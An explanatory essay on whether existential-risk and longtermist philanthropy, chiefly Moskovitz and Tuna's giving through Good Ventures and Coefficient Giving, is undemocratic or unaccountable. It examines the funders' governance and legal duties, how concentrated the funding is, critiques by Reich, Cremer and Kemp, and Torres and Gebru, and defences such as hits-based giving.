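# Is longtermist and existential-risk philanthropy undemocratic or unaccountable?

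## Who pays for existential-risk work, and who can hold them to account

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or, on wider definitions, of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism is the view that it is the main one. Many people who work on existential risk hold some version of longtermism, though people can want to avoid extinction without being longtermists. Many also came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Effective altruists give weight to how neglected a problem is, because they expect an extra dollar to do more good when the problem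 receives less money and effort.

Governments and older charities largely neglected existential-risk work in the 2010s, so a dollar would arguably go far there, and a handful of very rich people provided much of the money. The largest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures, mostly on the advice of Coefficient Giving, the grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until 2025.

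### Three complaints under one word

Critics call this arrangement undemocratic, and the word covers three complaints that need different evidence.

One objection is that the donors spend money on worries most people don't share. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, more or less accepts that premise. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he said that exactly the right role for philanthropy is to support "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument behind them but might never win a vote.

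Another complaint is that the donors are not accountable for their decisions. Accountability would mean that they had to explain those decisions to someone who could impose consequences, so publishing a list of grants is only part of accountability. The last complaint is that the money is too concentrated, so researchers and campaigners have no other funder to turn to if one donor refuses them.

Funding can be concentrated, narrow in outlook or unaccountable without being all three. Ten more billionaires with Moskovitz's philosophy would make it less concentrated but wouldn't widen the range of views behind it. A single national fund under an elected board would be accountable but extremely concentrated. A donor with average opinions could still decline to explain them to anybody.

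### From a fortune to a grantee

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on the progress of AI, is a convenient example of where the money goes. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

That money most likely came originally from Moskovitz and Tuna, who decide how much to give and when. Once they give money to the Good Ventures Foundation, they cannot take it back for their own use, but they keep most of the control over it. Good Ventures' *Governance* lists three board members: Tuna, the chair; Moskovitz, the secretary and treasurer; and Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ Capital. The foundation has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Stanford PACS's 2026 interview with Tuna.

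Catherine Brewer and Luke Muehlhauser, two grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, recommended a three-year renewal for Epoch worth $68 million, and the October payment is about a third of that. The internal check on such a recommendation is light. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation.

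Two boards oversee the grantmakers, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. The board of Coefficient Giving LLC, whose staff investigate and recommend grants, consists of Tuna (again the chair), Moskovitz, Berger, and Elie Hassenfeld, who runs the charity evaluator GiveWell. The separate research arm's board consists of Tuna, Moskovitz, Berger and Rakesh Mehta. The donors therefore hold half the seats on each board of the organisation that advises them. GiveWell discloses that Tuna also sits on its board. The couple also paid the adviser's running costs in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*.

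A recommendation meant for Good Ventures then goes back to the foundation, which can decline it. If it accepts, the payment may come from the foundation itself or from one of several other entities, including donor-advised funds, a public charity called Coefficient Giving Advisors, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a social welfare organisation. No one in this process holds a seat on behalf of the public, the grantees or the people a grant might affect.

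### What the law can reach

The Good Ventures Foundation has the heaviest legal duties on that path because it is a private foundation. US tax law requires such a foundation to pay out roughly 5% of the value of its investments each year in grants and related expenses, and imposes a 30% penalty tax on any shortfall. The foundation must also file a public annual return, Form 990-PF, which lists its trustees, its investments, and the recipient and amount of every grant. The law imposes further penalty taxes on most dealings between the foundation and its own donors or managers, and on spending for lobbying or elections. The Internal Revenue Service enforces these rules and can revoke the foundation's tax exemption. State attorneys general can sue trustees for misusing charitable assets and ask a judge to remove them. Ordinary citizens and rejected grant applicants generally cannot sue.

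A limited liability company that a donor uses for giving is exempt from nearly all of that. It has no minimum payout and does not have to publish its grants. It can invest in businesses, lobby, and spend on politics within election law. Its assets remain private property, so an attorney general's powers over charities mostly do not cover them. But its owners get a tax deduction only for what the company passes on to a charity, not for the money they put into the company.

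Other funding vehicles are only partly transparent. A social welfare organisation such as the Action Fund may lobby freely and files a public return, but it need not publicly name its donors. A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, and the charity's public return does not show which account a grant came from.

Coefficient Giving LLC makes no grants itself, so the couple's AI money does not simply disappear into a private company. However, the people who choose among applicants work for the LLC, which has very light legal duties. The entity with the strictest legal duties has three board members and no employees.

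Under these forms of oversight, officials can punish trustees for enriching themselves or hoarding funds, but not for making a lawful grant that turns out to be foolish. Tuna told Stanford PACS that governments answer to voters and businesses to shareholders, while "philanthropy faces fewer of these constraints". She considers this an advantage because it lets donors back work whose benefits are decades away. Her statement is also a fair description of the complaint that such philanthropy is unaccountable, in the sense defined above.

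### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of philanthropic funders, provides the most useful total for calculating shares of funding. Its figures are rough, often best guesses from public information.

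| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Six smaller funders | $29M | $50M |
| **Coefficient's share of the total** | **72%** | **56%** |

The $400 million is higher than Coefficient's own figure because the two counts include different grants. The bulletin adds up the public grants from two of Coefficient's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general, and leaves out any grants Coefficient did not publish. It counts some money twice, as when one funder on the list gives to another. It also omits governments, the AI companies' own safety teams, and the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group with a large endowment of its own. Including them in the total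 would lower the share.

It is hard to tell how far the share has fallen. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, which it estimated was about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a field of $450–750 million, of which $168 million would be only 22–37%. The most likely explanation is that the two figures are based on different definitions of the field. Even so, the same article acknowledges that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures make up "a concentrated share" of the funding.

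Coefficient's share is also larger than Moskovitz and Tuna's. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger reported directing over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, over $200 million of it from donors other than Good Ventures. If the AI grants had the same mix, the couple's share would be closer to 58% than 72%, which is still a majority from one household.

The best-known attempt to total this funding comes from a critic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI catastrophe. In an earlier count, reported by Fortune (2025), she traced more than $1 billion to a small circle that included Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried of the failed crypto exchange FTX. In her October 2026 map, she puts the total at about $2.9 billion, roughly 71% of it from Coefficient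 Giving.

The newer total mixes past grants, which record who paid, with projections, which have been poor in this field even over a few months. Berger warned in March 2026 that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but by September the organisation expected it to nearly triple. Mixing the two also hides the trend. Adding the two columns of the table above would give about $2.3 billion, 60% of it from Coefficient, even though Coefficient's share fell from 72% to 56% between the two years. Weiss-Blatt's 71% happens to be close to the 2025 share, but it measures something else. Her broader point, that one organisation supplies most of the philanthropic money, still holds.

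Each of these figures covers only part of Coefficient's giving. Coefficient expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, according to Smith, so AI safety accounts for roughly half. Coefficient and Good Ventures have also committed $4.5 billion over 2026–2028 to global health programmes that GiveWell recommends (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

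### When the main donor has second thoughts

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and by default would not enter new ones in the near term. It did not plan to fund research on whether digital minds could have moral status, and people in the field said that wild-animal welfare and the welfare of farmed shrimp were among the areas that lost funding.

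A five per cent cut is small for a foundation, but it could remove most of the budget of a group that works only in one of the dropped areas. Berger apologised to the grantees for the surprise and wrote that such heavy reliance on one funder was a "structural risk", especially in work on global catastrophes. His staff would also set a higher bar for proposals likely to take up much of Good Ventures' limited time and attention. The higher bar affects many more groups than those that lost grants, because the adviser now has to guess what the donor will find troublesome before deciding what to recommend.

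Moskovitz defended the decision publicly, writing that every grant takes his attention and exposes him politically, as well as costing him money, and that he no longer wanted to answer for work he did not believe in. He argued that his apparent power came from the absence of other donors, not from formal control, and he offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board. He has a point about the other donors, but leaving the board would have changed little while he could still withhold the money.

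Oliver Habryka gave a harsher account in May 2025, on the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. He is an interested party, because he runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, and Open Philanthropy had cut its funding for most of Lightcone's programmes. He claimed that Moskovitz grew more worried about his own reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this came to limit what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said projects had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

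Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode in reply but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Its AI governance team had already disputed similar claims in late 2024. The team wrote that most outside guesses about why it had refused a grant were wrong, and that Good Ventures was among the most flexible of the AI funders it advised. It also said that good proposals for policy work with conservatives were scarcer than money to fund them. Some of the podcast's listeners objected that "reputation" oversimplified Moskovitz's reasons, which included a sense of moral responsibility for the effects of his money.

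Coefficient Giving confirmed part of Habryka's claim in October 2025, when it acknowledged that Good Ventures passes over some outstanding opportunities, such as certain conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. This leaves the motive open, but for accountability the motive matters less than how the limit on funding ended. That same month, Good Ventures reopened to work on digital minds and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy, after the donors changed their minds. Grantees had complained, but they could not force the change or prevent the original cut.

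Dependence on funders can also affect what people are willing to say. The researcher Carla Zoe Cremer has reported pressure from colleagues who feared they would lose funders if criticism was published.

### Bringing in other donors

Coefficient has been trying to make itself less indispensable. Its partnerships team grew from two people to ten in 2025, and the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled. It advises over 20 individual donors on AI safety and tells them it can usually find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending in the field. Many of its top grantees want less than half of their funding to come from any single source, so a dollar from a new donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more. Coefficient has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches.

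These efforts diversify the sources of money more than the judgement about how to spend it, because donors who follow Coefficient Giving's advice rely on the same grantmakers. Coefficient seems aware of this. It welcomes funds that choose grants independently, such as Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and credits the latter with backing technical safety research while Coefficient itself was slow to act.

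FTX looked like a second major funder until it collapsed in 2022. The donors' fortunes are also less separate than they appear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn, Moskovitz, and the AI company employees whom the field expects to become its next large donors are all heavily exposed to AI company valuations.

Habryka made the clearest move of 2026 towards independent judgement when he announced Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to give away $20 million in its first year. Moskovitz is among its initial backers.

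## The case that this giving lacks democratic legitimacy

A decision has democratic legitimacy when the people it affects, or their representatives, had a fair say in it. The public had no say in the grants described above, but it also has no say when a librarian leaves her savings to the town library, and hardly anyone calls that undemocratic. So critics need to explain why very large gifts are different.

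### Reich on gifts as power

The most developed explanation comes from Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University (not Robert Reich, the former US labor secretary). In *Just Giving* (2018), he argues that big philanthropy is often an exercise of power because it converts private wealth into public influence. He thinks power in a democracy calls for scrutiny even when the person using it means well.

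In a Stanford Social Innovation Review essay on the book's argument, he contrasts foundations with businesses and governments, much as Tuna does, but as a complaint. A foundation has no customers to lose and faces no elections. "There's no way to unelect Bill and Melinda Gates," he writes. Grantees are well placed to notice a foundation's mistakes, but they have little incentive to mention them because they want the next grant.

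*Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to Reich in Boston Review, argues that this view of accountability is too formalistic. Federal judges never face voters either, yet informal pressures keep the Supreme Court roughly in line with election results. Foundations presumably feel such pressures too, and Moskovitz's reported worries about his reputation would be an example. But reputation restrains only donors who care about it, and the pressure comes from whichever people those donors listen to.

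Reich adds that taxpayers help to pay for the gifts. Suppose a donor with an income of $400 million gives $100 million in cash to her own foundation in 2026. Under the rules set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026), she can deduct only the amount above 0.5% of her income, or $98 million. Each deducted dollar saves someone in the top bracket 35 cents in federal tax, so the gift costs the Treasury $34.3 million and the donor $65.7 million, but she alone chooses where all $100 million goes. A single taxpayer who takes the standard deduction can deduct at most $1,000 of gifts a year.

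Founders often give shares instead of cash, which can make the subsidy larger or smaller. The donor can deduct the full market price of shares that have risen in value and never pays tax on the gain. At the top federal rate, that could be worth almost another $24 million compared with selling them. But she can deduct such gifts to a private foundation only up to 20% of her income each year and carry the excess forward for only five years. A billionaire who rarely sells shares may have too little income to use the whole deduction.

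The tax subsidy for donations gives the public some claim to a say in how they are used, but the public has the same claim over gifts to opera houses and churches, so the subsidy can't show that existential-risk giving is especially illegitimate. Reich doesn't base his case on the subsidy. He would replace the deduction with a flat, capped credit, and he acknowledges that Bill Gates would still have far more influence than other people.

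### Does longtermist giving pass Reich's own test?

Reich does not want to abolish foundations. In an earlier essay, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013), he argued that they could support democracy in two ways. They can fund public goods that government orthodoxy overlooks, and they can run long, risky experiments that companies and elected officials lack the patience for. He calls the second function "discovery", and it became his main justification for foundations in *Just Giving*.

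It comes with the condition that philanthropists gather evidence on what their experiments achieved and then "audition" for legitimacy by asking a democratic public to adopt the ones that worked. Reich repeated this condition in a July 2026 debate with Berger, which Asterisk published as *What should we do about all this AI money?* (Coefficient Giving helps to fund the magazine).

Existential-risk funders have long time horizons and tolerate failure. Coefficient practises hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few very large successes justify the whole. Berger said that perhaps 1% of the bets might generate all the value. It is harder for these funders to submit their results for governments to judge. Officials can inspect a new test for dangerous behaviour in AI models, or a cheap way to detect new viruses, and decide whether to adopt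 it. But a grant meant to make extinction slightly less likely over the next few centuries produces no result that a legislature could examine, even if it works perfectly.

Reich made a similar complaint in the debate, calling bets on events 300 years away largely "guesswork" and suggesting that Coefficient may in some respects have strayed too far from effectiveness. But he also recommended Coefficient to newly rich AI employees who want to give quickly and well without hiring a large staff. He is not hostile to AI safety work either, since he was a senior adviser at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024–2025. The guesswork objection does not apply to much of the AI funding, which pays for work on systems that exist now or may exist within a few years.

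Berger thought Reich was asking too much. He sees a large gift, like a small one, as a person acting on a view of what is good, and he pointed out that the children who would benefit from a malaria vaccine have no vote in US elections. Reich accepted the description but asked why it should entitle the giver to tax subsidies, perpetuity and limited accountability. He also said that his framework does not carry over directly to global giving, because there is no global state. It therefore does not directly cover giving to prevent human extinction, which is a global problem.

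In these remarks, Reich himself applies his theory to longtermism. Others have made the stronger charges that the field's idea of existential risk is itself undemocratic and that its donors are bending AI research to their beliefs.

### *Democratising Risk*

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, made the first of those charges from inside the field. Cremer was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received over $14 million from Open Philanthropy, and Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded.

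Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human life, for example through enhanced bodies or digital minds. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, so they think an extra happy person makes the world better. Strong longtermists hold that the main moral priority is the long-term future, which could be enormous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose papers founded the field, has estimated that it could hold 10^58 happy simulated lives, so the eight billion people alive today count for very little by comparison. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type, so a given author may hold only some of these beliefs.

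They offer limited evidence that few people share these beliefs. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes utilitarianism. For transhumanism, they use a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men and the median age was 30–33. They acknowledge that nobody knows how many people outside the association share its views, and the survey only shows who joins.

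The revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024), kept the 23.6% figure, which matches the share of consequentialists in the 2009 PhilPapers survey of philosophers. In the 2020 survey, about 31% endorsed consequentialism, compared with 37% for virtue ethics and 32% for deontology. Consequentialists were a minority in both surveys, and part of the rise may come from a change of method, because the later survey let people endorse more than one view.

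Newer evidence on public opinion is mixed. Matthew Coleman and colleagues, in *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* (2023), ran five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. Respondents wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction. But the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and respondents thought it would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority. A strong longtermist would make prevention the highest priority at much lower odds, so Cremer and Kemp are probably right that strong longtermism is unusual, though respondents would apparently like more of the work that the donors fund.

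The paper's more original argument concerns the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's version includes any permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". By that definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, speaks more neutrally of threats to humanity's "longterm potential". He proposes to make the world safe first and work out what that potential is later, in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to our potential without already having some idea of what it is. For instance, Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as a catastrophe, and they see no neutral reason why it must be one. They propose that researchers study the risk of extinction separately from the question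 of which futures are worth having.

The values in the definition affect what people recommend. A transhumanist sees slowing technology down as a danger in itself, while someone else may see speeding it up that way. Bostrom has discussed fitting every citizen with a "freedom tag" full of cameras and microphones, in case some invention ever makes it easy to destroy civilisation. His argument is conditional on such an invention, but everyone would have to live under the surveillance, including people who would rather take the chance.

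Cremer and Kemp also object that Ord's book favours research on safe advanced AI over delaying AI. That is now a weaker criticism of the donors, because the Future of Life Institute, which began with $10 million from Elon Musk and later received Buterin's support, organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause.

As a remedy, they follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore in proposing that assemblies of ordinary citizens debate and approve the field's policy recommendations. They also want to survey people about what they want from the future and recruit a wider mix of researchers. They argue that this would produce better judgements as well as fairer ones, and cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which diverse groups of problem-solvers outperformed groups of more able individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that Hong and Page's theorem shows much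 less than that.

Cremer and Kemp have better evidence that voters restrain extreme measures, since democracies tend to prevent famines and citizens' assemblies on climate have backed strong action. But they mention that many people think the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops. A cautious assembly could block a useful safeguard as easily as a dangerous one.

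### The paper's reception

When the paper came out, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. She said that some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. They said in private that people who criticised central figures in EA could lose their funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear was warranted.

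No funder makes a threat in her account, and William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the EA movement, responded by offering to fund in-depth criticism. The episode is still evidence that concentrated funding does harm, because scholars can censor each other based on a guess about what a donor would think, even if the donor does nothing.

Defenders replied that people can oppose extinction without accepting the techno-utopian approach. Almost every moral view condemns the death of everyone alive, and Cremer and Kemp themselves assume that most people would want to avoid it. Someone who gives future lives only a little weight might well support much of what longtermist donors fund. Suppose that eight billion ordinary humans go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, each for 80 years. That makes 10 trillion lives. If she gives each of them 1% of the weight of a present life, they count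 as 100 billion, more than ten times the present population. The charge of imposing strange values is therefore weak against a grant for detecting engineered pandemics, but much stronger against a grant that makes sense only to someone who wants the galaxy full of digital people.

Some also replied that a research community need not be representative of the public. People who care most about a neglected subject are more likely to study it, just as people with other values predominate in other fields. Cremer and Kemp's best answer is that these scholars also advise governments. A report by the UN secretary-general mentions existential risks, and a think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, passes the field's advice to the UK government. Specialisation seems harmless in research but less so when researchers propose policies that would bind everyone, though they would still have to persuade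 elected politicians.

### Torres, Gebru and TESCREAL

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, noted in *Against Longtermism*, a 2021 Aeon essay, that EA had about $46 billion in committed funding. Torres warned that a few billionaires were giving political influence to a philosophy that can make present suffering look trivial beside trillions of future lives. The $46 billion was wealth rather than grants, and much of it belonged to Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed the next year.

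The argument doesn't need such a large total, because it is about people who believe almost everything is at stake and whom few outsiders can refuse. But Torres's most alarming examples are actions a longtermist could in theory justify, not grants the donors have made. Leading longtermists, including Ord and MacAskill, say they reject violating people's rights for the sake of the future.

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's ethical AI team and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, made a narrower claim in Wired in 2022. She argued that research priorities follow funding, and that EA's donors had drawn AI research towards a hypothetical superintelligence and away from harms that AI systems were already doing to marginalised people. The donors plausibly did draw research towards superintelligence, given how few other philanthropists funded AI safety. Whether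 this reduced work on existing harms is harder to establish, because new money can bring new people into a field without taking anyone away from other work. Gebru gave examples of the funding's reach but did not measure what it displaced.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Torres and Gebru treat the seven ideologies in the acronym (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) as one family of ideas with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that this family motivates the race to build artificial general intelligence, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. On their view, the people who warn about superintelligence and the people rushing to build it belong to the same camp. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test.

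When the term began to circulate in 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected that it lumps together groups with different politics and leaves out left-wing transhumanists. Hughes has a stake in the matter because he used to run the World Transhumanist Association, but examples that support the objection are easy to find. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, listed "existential risk" among the ideas he opposes in a 2023 manifesto. Many effective altruists give mainly to malaria prevention. Torres has answered that accelerationists and safety advocates want much the same posthuman future and differ over how carefully to approach it. That is true of some of them, but not of a donor who simply wants her grandchildren to survive. Shared intellectual origins are also poor evidence about whether a particular grant is legitimate.

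### The philosophers' institutional critique

Some political philosophers had already criticised EA on different grounds, mainly for its response to global poverty. Jennifer Rubenstein, Emma Saunders-Hastings and Reich all responded to Peter Singer, the philosopher who did most to inspire the movement, in a 2015 forum described in HistPhil's *In The Boston Review* (2015). The political scientist Ken Opalo's *On effective altruism* quotes Rubenstein's complaint that EA excludes poor people and encourages a saviour complex in its members. She argued that once the cheap health gains run out, donors will have to follow the lead of activists in poor countries, and that EA does not prepare them to do so.

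Saunders-Hastings argues more generally in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that a gift can do a great deal of good and still put people in an objectionable relationship with the donor, if the donor takes over decisions that belong to the public or overrides the recipients' judgement about their own lives. Applied to existential risk, her objection would stand even if the donors were right about AI.

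Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, agrees with critics that free health services from abroad can relieve governments of the pressure to provide their own. These critics usually want donors to fund political reform instead, but Lechterman doubts that this would be much better. Randomised trials can show that bed nets work but are little help in choosing between political reforms, so donors who insist on measurement will drift towards superficial ones. More advocacy money from the affluent can also drown out poorer people. Lechterman was writing about poverty, but his worry about advocacy arguably applies even more to existential risk, because donors can't hand out protection from a dangerous AI system as they can bed nets, and much of the work has to go through governments.

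In *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2018), Brian Berkey had already answered the basic complaint that effective altruists neglect institutions. He argued that if reforming institutions would do more good than direct aid, EA's own principles favour reform, and the critics and effective altruists disagree only about the facts. If reform would do less good, the critics have to explain why donors should choose it anyway.

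Berkey's argument works well against the charge of neglect but less well against Saunders-Hastings, who could accept all of the donors' estimates of impact and still object that the decision was not theirs to make. An effective altruist might answer that domination is also a harm, and that donors should subtract it from the good a grant does, but the donors would then be judging how much their own power matters.

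## The defence of private giving, and the dispute over who else could decide

Defenders of existential-risk philanthropy argue that somebody had to pay for the work, and that the critics haven't found anyone better to choose the grants. They rarely claim that the public agreed to this giving.

### Neglect and urgency

People who will be alive in 2200 could lose everything through decisions made today, and they can't vote on them. Elected governments answer to people who will vote in the next few years, so they have weak incentives to spend money on a danger that may be decades away. A donor can start immediately, without persuading a legislature. Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI risk in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT. Its chief executive argues in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that without this early work, fewer people with AI experience would have been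 ready to help when governments became interested, and policymakers would have been slower to act. He is judging his own organisation, though its early start is documented.

The argument from neglect can also be put mathematically. Where it lacked clear data, Open Philanthropy assumed that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to the field's existing funding, so a dollar would do ten times as much good in a $100 million field as in an equally important and tractable $1 billion field. The argument therefore weakens as a field grows. The funders in the earlier table expect to give over three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so an extra dollar would do less than a third as much good, unless the problem has become more important or easier to work on.

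The neglect of a danger is a good reason to fund work on it, but it doesn't settle who should choose the grants. A donor could agree that a danger is neglected and give the money to a national academy of sciences or a panel of randomly selected citizens. Future people can't vote in elections, but they have no say in Moskovitz and Tuna's decisions either. Urgency is a better argument for letting donors choose, since consultation takes time, but a funder that has worked on AI since 2015 has had time to set up a slower process with consultation alongside its fast one. Defenders therefore need to show either that the donors' advisers choose better than anyone else would, or that donors would give less if they couldn't choose.

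### Why hits-based giving rejects consensus

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder and former chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made the first of those arguments in 2016 in his case for hits-based giving. He would value a grant certain to prevent 500 deaths the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He also suspects the biggest successes tend to come from ideas that most people doubt, because ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal usually have funders already. One of his examples is the contraceptive pill. By one historian's account, Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on it.

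Karnofsky concludes that as few people as possible should make the decisions, because many people with different views who compromise will probably find something reasonable, but seldom something extraordinary. Coefficient Giving still holds this view. Its *Hits-Based Giving* argues by comparison that if committees of seasoned professionals launched all startups, there would be many solid businesses and few breakthroughs.

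In an invented example, a donor could spend $10 million on a reliable health programme that prevents 500 deaths per $1 million, or 5,000 in all. Instead she makes ten grants of $1 million to unproven projects. Each has a 10% chance of preventing 6,000 deaths and otherwise achieves nothing. Nine fail and one succeeds, preventing 1,000 more deaths than the health programme would have. If the public had voted on each grant separately, and most voters had supported only projects that would probably work, the public would have rejected all ten, including the one that succeeded.

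The donor in this example had a 35% chance of seeing all ten projects fail. She could also have been wrong about the odds. If each project's real chance of success was below about 8.3%, the safe programme was better on average and the voters were right to refuse. Ten grants are far too few to tell 8% from 10%, so a slightly overconfident donor could go years without finding out.

Failed projects can also do harm. If one of the nine failures had caused 1,500 deaths, the donor's net total would be 4,500, which is worse than the safe programme. The people who died would have had no say in the decision to fund the project, whereas when a venture capitalist backs a bad company, the losses fall mostly on investors who accepted the risk. Karnofsky recommends considering the worst plausible case before making a grant, but the same few people who decide on the grant make that estimate.

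Even if the donor's estimates are good, the example is only an argument against voting on each grant. Elected representatives can approve a budget for risky research and let specialists choose the projects, as the US Congress does with the military research agency DARPA. DARPA's managers can fund projects that will probably fail, and Congress can question them or cut their budget. Karnofsky makes a good case for giving experts discretion, but they can have it and still be accountable to someone.

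Coefficient counts among its successes early support for the protein-design laboratory of David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and campaigns that won cage-free pledges from over 2,700 companies. It also admits failures, such as advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, when most of the proposed government funding never arrived. None of the three successes it features is mainly about existential risk, where it is much harder to tell whether a grant has worked.

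### Alexander's defence of billionaire giving

In *Against Against Billionaire Philanthropy* (2019), the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander argues that if giving earns billionaires more abuse than buying mansions and yachts, they will presumably buy more of them. He noticed that people had spent years criticising Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million gift to schools in Newark, while he had never heard of Zuckerberg's $59 million estate at Lake Tahoe. Alexander estimates that the Gates Foundation may have saved ten million lives, so he thinks making a point about inequality isn't worth scaring off even one donor like Gates.

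This is a strong reason not to drive donors away, but a weaker reason to leave their choices alone, because criticism can change what they fund. Moskovitz narrowed his giving partly because of the attention and political exposure that grants brought him, but he didn't stop.

Alexander also asks where the money would go otherwise. Moskovitz and Tuna have paid for efforts to reform the American bail system. If the government had taxed that money away, he argues, far more of it would have gone to locking people up than to reform. He adds that the federal budget in 2019 was about $4 trillion, 400 times what billionaires gave. That should reassure people who worry about philanthropy taking over the whole country, but it is much less reassuring about a small field in which one organisation directs most of the philanthropic money.

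One of his comparisons makes private giving look larger than it was. He calculates that the federal government spent about $369 million a year on programmes mainly about climate change, and contrasts this with a $600 million pledge from the Hewlett Foundation. But the foundation spread its pledge over five years, so it was giving about $120 million a year, or a third as much as the government. That is still a remarkable amount for a single foundation.

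On democracy, Alexander points out that Gates had a 76% approval rating when Congress had 19%, and that voters' representatives wrote the tax laws that favour philanthropy. Those laws give private giving some democratic authority. The approval rating gives it much less, since people can admire Gates's vaccine work without wanting him, or a less famous donor, to decide how the world prepares for advanced AI.

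Alexander's best argument is about pluralism, which Reich also values. When President Bush restricted federal money for stem cell research in 2001, private donors helped keep the research going. Alexander worries that a society with one source of money has a single point of failure. I think many critics of existential-risk funding would agree and add that existential-risk work has had much the same problem because of its reliance on Open Philanthropy.

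### What the funders disclose

Defenders also point to the funders' openness. In its early years, Open Philanthropy generally published an in-depth account of each grant, but it dropped that default in September 2016 (Open Philanthropy, *Why we don't write in detail about every grant*). In *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about AI risk that still only outlined the reasoning. He also wrote that general readers sent few useful criticisms and that detailed accounts could help a grantee's political opponents. He cut back on the word "transparency" because it implied a completeness he no longer aimed for.

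Open Philanthropy has published less about its grants since then. In August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with grantees. Davis (2018) reported in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* that staff no longer expected, as they had early on, to publish an in-depth review of how each grant performed. In 2023 Open Philanthropy stopped naming most individual recipients and removed some names from old pages, according to its *Our process for publishing grant pages*.

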